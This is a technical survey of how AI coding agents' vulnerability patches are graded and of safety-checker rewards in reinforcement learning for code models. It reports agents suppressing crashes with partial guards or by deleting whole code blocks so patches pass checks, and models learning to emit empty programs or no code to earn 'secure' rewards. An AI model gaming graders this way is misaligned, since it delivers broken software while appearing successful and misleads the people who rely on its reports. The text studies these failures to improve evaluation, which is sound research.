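- For programs stuck in an infinite loop, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes. The previous section described the same bad repair for `largest_loop`.
- A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because converting a pixel's colour there depends on its neighbours.
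- One patch removed a call that freed memory. This caused a memory leak, which a grader would notice only if it checked for leaks as well as invalid accesses.

Manual review is expensive. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 to generate, and checking them took a person-week.

Newer models have improved the results but have not eliminated the problem. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a similar experiment with ten combinations of agents and models from early 2026. The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, compared with 33 for the earlier Claude Code baseline. Of the patches that passed automatic validation, 20–40% were still wrong, depending on the combination.

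### PatchBench: too few crash inputs, and no check of behaviour

A wrong patch can pass the usual grade when the vulnerability still causes a crash on some other input, which a more thorough check of crash-freedom would detect. It can also pass when the program no longer crashes but gives wrong results, and no check of crash-freedom can detect that.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch with both faults for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler translates Ruby code into instructions for a virtual machine. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, which the virtual machine then unpacks. One kind of assignment adds two values to the ordinary arguments, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments, but the compiler compared the number with 14. With exactly 13, it passed 15 separate values, and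 the virtual machine treated the first one as an array and read outside its memory.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first value really is an array. The crash input then ran without an error, but two problems remained:

- Other routines in the virtual machine unpack arguments without the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds.
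- If the first value happens to be an array, the check succeeds and the virtual machine uses that array's contents as the complete argument list. With `[10, 20]` as the first of the 15 values, it would use 10 and 20 and ignore the other 14 values.

PatchBench has 213 difficult C and C++ tasks in which the proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. They did this because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised them. The researchers also checked every reference fix by hand.

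The grading had two steps. The first used fuzzing to find more inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, typically a few dozen, and required the patched program to handle all of them without a sanitizer error. The second used harmless inputs and required the patched program to produce the same output as the reference version, cause no new sanitizer errors, and pass the project's tests.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the three best of 11 agents passed at each stage, followed by the losses in percentage points.

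| Agent | Known crash input | More crash inputs | Behaviour as well | Lost to more crash inputs | Lost to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 16.9 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 22.1 | 18.8 |

The losses average about 17 and 21 points across all 11 agents, so the two weaknesses of the usual grade matter about equally. Even a full proof of memory safety would address only the first weakness.

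The second step also includes a generic check for new sanitizer errors, but this accounts for little of the loss. Only 1.9% of Codex's results failed that check, so at least 20 of the 22.5 points Codex lost come from wrong output or failed tests.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, because some patches fail both. The published pass rates imply that 4–7 of the 15.5 points Codex lost on the additional crash inputs came from patches that would also have failed the behaviour check. Checking behaviour first would have removed 26–29 points and left only 9–12 for the crash inputs.

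A grader that used all the crash inputs but ignored behaviour would have accepted 81.7% of Codex's results, and 28% of those would have been wrong.

### How the agents silenced crashes

Of the 81 Codex patches that handled the known crash input but failed a later check, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash, such as a bounds test or an early return. Other patches removed the crash by changing what the program does. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop and stopped an overflow, but the resulting model had a different number of faces. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Like the do-nothing program in the first section, deleted code cannot access invalid memory.

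The prompt told every agent to fix the root cause and keep the program correct. But it supplied only two commands for checking the result, one to compile the program and one to replay the crash input. An agent that relied on them would not find out if it had broken anything else. Raising the compute budget per task from $5 to $25 increased Codex's final score by only 2.3 points.

The usual grade can also rank agents wrongly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the known crash in 96.2% of tasks, the fourth-highest rate, but solved 42.3% under the full grade, which placed it eighth. The same agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped the crash in only 77.9% of tasks but solved 44.1%.

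### How far these rates apply

Replaying one crash input gives much weaker evidence than the checks in most earlier sections, which cover many inputs at once. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) had one AI agent patch a program and another attack the result, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the original one. Because a crash replay tests only one input, a high failure rate after it is not evidence that a completed model check would be equally unreliable about memory safety.

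Task selection also affects the rates. PatchBench excludes vulnerabilities that developers fixed in a function listed in the crash report, where an agent can easily find the right place. In the older benchmark that Shen and colleagues examined, only 92 of 300 tasks had their fix outside the listed functions, so the failure rate on ordinary vulnerabilities could be much lower than on PatchBench. PVBench and AIxCC did not select tasks this way, but many of their accepted patches were wrong too.

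A comparison with the developers' fix can reject good patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that two sound repairs may handle an input differently if the requirements do not specify what should happen. They also cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' code, some because they changed a different part of the program. A grader should therefore not require a patch to match the developers' text. AutoPatchBench's comparison of internal variables is also stricter than necessary, because two programs can store different intermediate values and still produce the same output.

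PatchBench compares only the output, and there is some evidence that this works well. Eighteen Codex patches failed only the output comparison, and the researchers judged all 18 to be wrong on manual review. The full grade was slightly too lenient, because about 7% of the Codex patches it accepted left part of the cause unfixed. Counting these as failures would reduce Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

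Finally, the error rate depends on what counts as correct. *CodeMechanic* (2026) classifies 51 patches that its repair system produced and that passed crash replay. Seventeen broke intended functionality, and 17 were equivalent to the developers' repair. The other 17 blocked the reported invalid access but left related problems unfixed or could silently mishandle malformed input. The error rate is 33% if the last group counts as correct and 67% if it does not. A company that needs an emergency fix might accept such patches, while the project's maintainers might not.

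### Checking behaviour without the developers' fix

A grader of new patches has no developers' fix to compare them with. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) instead uses the vulnerable program as the reference. A patch should normally preserve that program's behaviour on inputs that did not crash it.

One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The vulnerable function reads a number from a name and uses it as an array index without checking whether it is too large. A faulty patch adds a limit but also reverses the test for whether the function read the number successfully. The patched function therefore rejects every valid name and never reaches the array. The patched code builds, passes the project's tests and no longer crashes. The vulnerable version creates a file when given a valid name, so running both versions on one such name exposes the mistake.

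Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones, all of which stopped the original crash. They made the wrong patches by altering developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. They used a language model to generate harmless inputs that might reveal a difference.

| Check | Wrong patches caught |
|---|---|
| Run harmless inputs and look for crashes or build failures | 6% |
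| Compare the values that the affected function writes | 64% |

The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches, in some cases because the developers had deliberately changed behaviour on inputs that did not crash. In one fix, they made a function return an error where it had previously continued. A flag is therefore better used as a reason to review a patch than as a reason to fail it.

Suppose 40 of every 100 patches that pass the usual grade are wrong. At these rates, the comparison would catch about 26 of them and flag 11 of the 60 correct patches. A little under a quarter of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. The real figure could differ, because mistakes made by altering a correct fix may be easier or harder to detect than those an AI system makes itself.

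Another option is to generate several patches and have a model choose among them. When Team Atlanta tried this, they told the model only that every candidate had passed automatic validation. Its choices usually produced at least as many correct repairs as the best single agent, and three candidates gave the best average result. Comparing the patches side by side may make an unnecessary check or a misplaced guard easier to notice. But the model can't choose a correct patch if all the candidates contain the same mistake.

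Neither method would reliably catch the faulty patch to PHP's `range`. Judging by the code that Yu and colleagues published, the patch appears to change the result only for calls that used to crash, and the old program has no result to compare for those calls. Several models could also agree that an error is a sensible response. A grader needs PHP's documentation, or a test based on it, to establish that `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers.

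## Safety checks as a reward in training code models

A mistake in grading a finished patch affects only that patch, but if a developer trains a model with the same grader, its mistakes affect all the code the model writes afterwards.

In reinforcement learning for code, the model writes several programs for the same task, and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above average, and less likely to write programs like the rest. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates an "advantage" for each program:

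advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), compares each program with a predicted score instead of the group's mean.

The usual reward is the share of tests a program passes. Somebody has to supply tests for every task, and if every attempt fails them all, as is common on hard tasks, the model learns nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) ran three open models on programming-contest problems, and even the best passed all the tests on only 14.3% of them. Generic checks appeal to trainers because they need no reference solution and can distinguish between two programs that both fail.

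### The empty program

Suppose half the reward is for passing the tests and half is for a clean safety check. The model makes four attempts at a task. Three fail the tests and trigger warnings, so they score 0. The fourth is an empty program, which fails the tests but triggers no warnings, so it scores 0.5.

The group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.217. The empty program's advantage is therefore (0.5 − 0.125)/0.217, or about 1.7, while each of the others gets about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to write empty programs.

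Giving safety less weight does not help here. If a clean check were worth only 0.01, the empty program would score 0.01 and the others 0. The standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so the empty program's advantage would still be 1.7.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model only for code in which their analyser found no problems, and the model learned to produce empty programs or just comments. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report in *PurpCode* that their models also learned that producing no code is always "secure".

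### Sums, gates and penalties

The obvious remedy is a gate that counts the safety score only if the program passes its tests. The empty program then gets no reward, but all four attempts in the example above score 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. A softer gate multiplies the safety score by the share of tests passed. The table compares these rules when tests and safety each make up half the reward.

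| Program | Sum | Strict gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails every test, flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the tests, clean | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes every test, flagged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes every test, clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, an empty program gets the same reward as a correct program with one warning, even if the warning is a false alarm. The soft gate avoids this and still gives credit for partial progress. It also saves computing time, because the grader can skip the safety check for any program that passes no tests.

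Under GRPO, subtracting points for warnings has the same effect as adding points for their absence. Taking 0.5 from every flagged program makes all scores 0.5 lower than adding 0.5 to every unflagged program would, so the advantages are identical. A penalty helps only if it applies to programs that do too little.

Liu and colleagues used a rule of this kind. On secure-coding tasks, a response earned 1 if it contained code and the analyser found no problem, 0.8 if it contained no code, and 0 if the code was flagged. They kept the 0.8 because a model should refuse malicious requests. But a model whose code passes less than 80% of the time scores higher on average by refusing. The team also trained the model on ordinary coding tasks with tests and on harmless security questions that it was supposed to answer. Despite the incentive to refuse, the share of harmless requests the model answered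 on one benchmark rose from 90.1% to 97.9% in a controlled experiment.

Partial credit for running at all can bring the empty program back. Sijwali and Saha gave 60% of the reward for function and 40% for a clean report from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. To help the model get started, they awarded part of the functional score in stages:

| Stage reached | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Not valid Python | 0 |
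| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × *k*/*T* |

An empty Python file is valid and runs without an error, so it gets a reward of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. That is more than the 0.6 given to a program that passes every test but has the worst possible Bandit score.

The pilot used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 20 test problems, which was too small to show whether this matters. After training, the best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45%, and passed at least one test on a single problem, up from none. Bandit found no issues in any version's programs, even though one version wrote valid Python only 15% of the time, so a perfect safety score did not require working code.

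### Training on tests, safety or both

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. Their system, REAL, scores a program's quality as 1 if an analyser finds no problem and 0 otherwise, then averages this with the share of tests passed. Code that does not run gets −1. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO on 655 security tasks from SecCodePLT+ and on 339 database tasks from SafeSQL. The database tasks test for SQL injection, in which text typed by an attacker becomes part of a database command. The table gives results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on tasks not used in training.

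| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | No flaw found | Both | SafeSQL: works | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Analyser only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Average of both | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on tests alone made the database code work more often but almost always left it open to injection. The best argument for including a safety check in the reward is that a model trained only on tests may learn unsafe shortcuts. Adding the check lowered the functional score by only one or two points compared with training on tests alone.

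Rewarding models only for passing the analyser harmed smaller models more. On a third set of tasks, where the analyser checked for problems such as missing type information, the smallest model's share of working programs fell from 20% to 4%, while 99.8% of its programs passed the analyser.

However, Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same analyser that supplied the reward, so the table does not show whether the code became safer or only better at passing that analyser. The analyser covers weaknesses such as injection but not memory safety.

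### Gains under a different grader

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains hold up. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO, giving half the reward for tests and half for security, and compared three ways of judging security: REAL's analyser; SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code for security; and their own system, FALCON, which attacks each program with generated scripts and looks for evidence that an attack succeeded.

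The table gives the percentage of programs that were both functional and secure in a separate evaluation that played no part in the reward.

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
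| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

Training reward rose steadily for every model, but the smaller model's score in the separate evaluation eventually fell when it trained with REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone. Combining those two did not help, but combining either with FALCON did. FALCON's developers ran this comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The decline under the other two rewards is a reason for caution whichever system is best.

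The results for PurpCode also depend heavily on the grader. Liu and colleagues used Amazon's analyser CodeGuru for the security reward. In their controlled experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that a different analyser, CodeQL, rated secure rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On a benchmark that runs the code and requires it to be both functional and secure, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. The published scores on that benchmark are all multiples of 4%, which suggests it has 25 tasks, so the gain was probably one task. General coding ability barely changed, with one benchmark up 2.5 points and another down 2.1.

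CodeQL was also not a fully independent test, because the team had used it to help select training data. A good CodeQL score is weak evidence of usefulness. SafeCoder, an earlier training method, scored 97.9% with CodeQL but only 20% on the benchmark that runs the code, and its model answered 26% of harmless requests.

Other methods for secure code generation have the same problem. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-examined three methods that do not use reinforcement learning, including SafeCoder. Static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37–60% of the programs rated secure did not work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports that some techniques appeared to improve security by deleting the code that contained the weakness.

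### Rewards without tests

A gate needs tests, and generic checks are most attractive when there are none. SecCoderX, which Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, instead compares each program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training. A separate model judges whether the new program is secure. The reward is

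*f* + *v* + *l* + *v* × *l* × (1 + *a*)

Here *f* is 1 for correct formatting, and *v* is 2 if the program is judged secure and 0 otherwise. The length score *l* is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one. Moderate cuts beyond that range get a milder penalty, and larger changes score −2. The score *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

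A secure program of similar length with a similarity of 0.8 receives a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure program of similar length receives 2. An empty program with no similarity receives 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, which is now the lowest reward of the three.

This rule keeps programs looking like the originals but doesn't ensure that they work like them. A program with one reversed comparison could still get nearly full marks, and if the original was wrong, programs are still compared against it. On a benchmark with executable tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs rose from 33.6% to 38.7%, but its functional score fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, and its combined score rose by only 1.4 points. The experiments covered five languages, including C and C++.

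A working program in another language is a better reference. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate C functions into Rust. They ran each C function on generated inputs and used its outputs as tests. One part of the reward is the share of tests the translation passes, or −1 if it does not compile or passes none. A second part scores the model's reasoning.

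The Rust compiler partially checks memory safety here, because it rejects many invalid uses of memory outside `unsafe` blocks. A model could avoid this check by writing more unsafe code, which the reward does not directly penalise. In the experiments, the unsafe rate still fell by about 13% on both industrial and Linux code. The method also teaches the model rules for writing idiomatic Rust, so the reward may not have caused the drop.

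### Memory-safety tools as the reward

No published training run appears to use verdicts from Miri, CBMC or ESBMC as its reward. The closest is FALCON, which treats a program as insecure if an attack causes a memory error or makes a sanitizer stop the program. If neither happens, it uses 21 fixed rules to check for signs of other successful attacks, such as an injected command.

On test inputs with known outcomes, the crash check alone detected 68% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of secure runs. The static analyser CodeQL detected 34% and wrongly flagged 18%. The crash check had an advantage in this comparison because someone had already found inputs that expose the problems, whereas in training a language model has to find them.

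Le and colleagues count a program as secure unless they have direct evidence of a violation, even when no attack script produced usable evidence, because repeatedly penalising correct code could make the model overcautious. But this rule also rewards code that is hard to attack within the available time, much like counting time-outs as passes. If trainers reuse the same attack scripts throughout a run, the model may learn to withstand only those attacks, so Le and colleagues suggest generating new scripts periodically.

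### A verifier whose verdict can be overruled

Training with a program verifier can reward both safety and correct function if each task comes with a functional specification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs and their proofs in Dafny and in Nagini, a verifier for Python. A verifier generates separate statements to prove, called obligations. Some obligations state that the program produces the results its specification requires, and others state that it stays within array bounds and terminates.

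A simple pass-or-fail reward would often give every attempt 0. The researchers therefore use the share of obligations proved in each category, weighted by importance. When the model writes both code and proof, required results have a weight of 1, memory-related safety 0.5 and termination 0.25. Suppose a program proves three of four required results and both safety obligations, but not termination. Its partial score is

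(1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.75 ≈ 0.71.

The researchers count the task's obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its score by setting itself easier ones. Generic checks alone have no fixed list of obligations, because what needs checking depends on the code.

A full proof adds 2 points. An audit then looks for two ways of cheating, changing the specification and assuming something the model was supposed to prove. It can overrule the verifier:

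| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit can still favour trivial programs. In one of the paper's examples, a function must find the first position of a value in an array. Its answer must be within range, point to the value if there is one, and have no matching element before it. A function that always returns 0 meets the first and third requirements, and training would reinforce it if every other attempt did worse. The 2-point bonus helps once some attempts succeed. For example, in a group of four that includes one complete proof with a score of 3, a program scoring 0.67 is below average.

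The researchers trained models with up to 35 billion parameters. For the largest, these are the percentages of unseen tasks on which it produced a fully verified program:

| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, short Dafny programs | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Proof, models of changes to Python projects | 56.3 | 100 |
| Rust programs checked by Verus | 17.2 | 36.6 |

A model trained with a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team reported each model's best version on the test tasks. But the Verus result is good evidence that the improvement was not specific to one tool, since training included neither Verus nor Rust proofs.

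In a further experiment, the model also had to fix the actual Python project. The share of unseen issues it resolved, judged by the project's hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The reward also included tests, so the gain does not show that proofs alone improve patches. The gain depended on a second model that helped complete the proofs, and without that help the resolution rate showed no clear upward trend.

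This method avoids sacrificing function for safety because a fully verified program has to meet the requirements for both. But it needs a functional specification for every task, and the median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines long.

### Time, noise and blind spots

Verification can also slow training down. A training step with 128 tasks and eight attempts at each produces 1,024 programs. Checking them would take 75 core-hours at 4.4 minutes of processor time each, the average for a run in the 2026 verification competition. With 512 cores, this is about nine minutes, nearly as long as the 611 seconds an entire PurpCode training step took. The step may also have to wait for the slowest check to finish. A shorter time limit reduces the delay but leaves more programs undecided.

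Static analysers are faster but can spend much of their time starting up. Liu and colleagues combined many programs into one analysis request, which let them check thousands in under a minute. They also adjusted the number of tasks drawn at each step to compensate for tasks on which every attempt scored the same. If attempts had received different scores on only 40% of the previous step's tasks, they drew 250 tasks to get about 100 useful ones. This adjustment makes a strict gate more practical, but it can't help with tasks the model never solves.

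False alarms can do more harm in training than in a report. Suppose all four attempts are correct and safe, but the analyser wrongly flags one. Under the sum rule, the flagged program scores 0.5 and the other three score 1, which gives the flagged program an advantage of −1.7, as if it were seriously defective. The soft gate gives the same result. As a model improves, a growing share of its training signal can come from false alarms.

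Random errors in the reward, such as time-outs on a busy machine, partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent errors teach the model to avoid whatever triggers them. *Decalage* (2026) describes tests in which ESBMC reported 123 violations in functions from AI-written C++ code and located 96 of them (78%) inside its own simplified models of the C++ library. Some of those 96 may reflect real misuse of the library, and the researchers did not inspect them individually. But a reward based on all 123 could teach a model to avoid the standard library.

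An analyser may also give almost no useful signal. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports one benchmark on which 62–87% of working programs failed a security test, but the analysers flagged only about 5% of them. In another comparison, the analysers flagged most programs, secure or not, and a flagged program was only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as an average one. In both cases, most attempts at a task would get the same security score, and the few differences would be mostly noise.

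Training against a single tool does not address the errors that tool misses. In *The Illusion of Safety*, only about 7% of the C++ programs flagged by sanitizers or ESBMC were flagged by both. A model could therefore eliminate every sanitizer report on its training inputs without changing most of the code that ESBMC flags. Adding ESBMC to the reward would widen coverage but also introduce its false alarms.

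A trainer can detect this kind of overfitting by keeping one grader out of the reward and running it regularly, along with functional tests the model has never seen. If the reward rises while scores on these checks fall, as happened with the smaller model in the FALCON experiment, it is time to stop training or change the reward. But a trainer who uses the withheld grader to choose the best version of a model is also optimising for that grader, so the final evaluation needs a different one.
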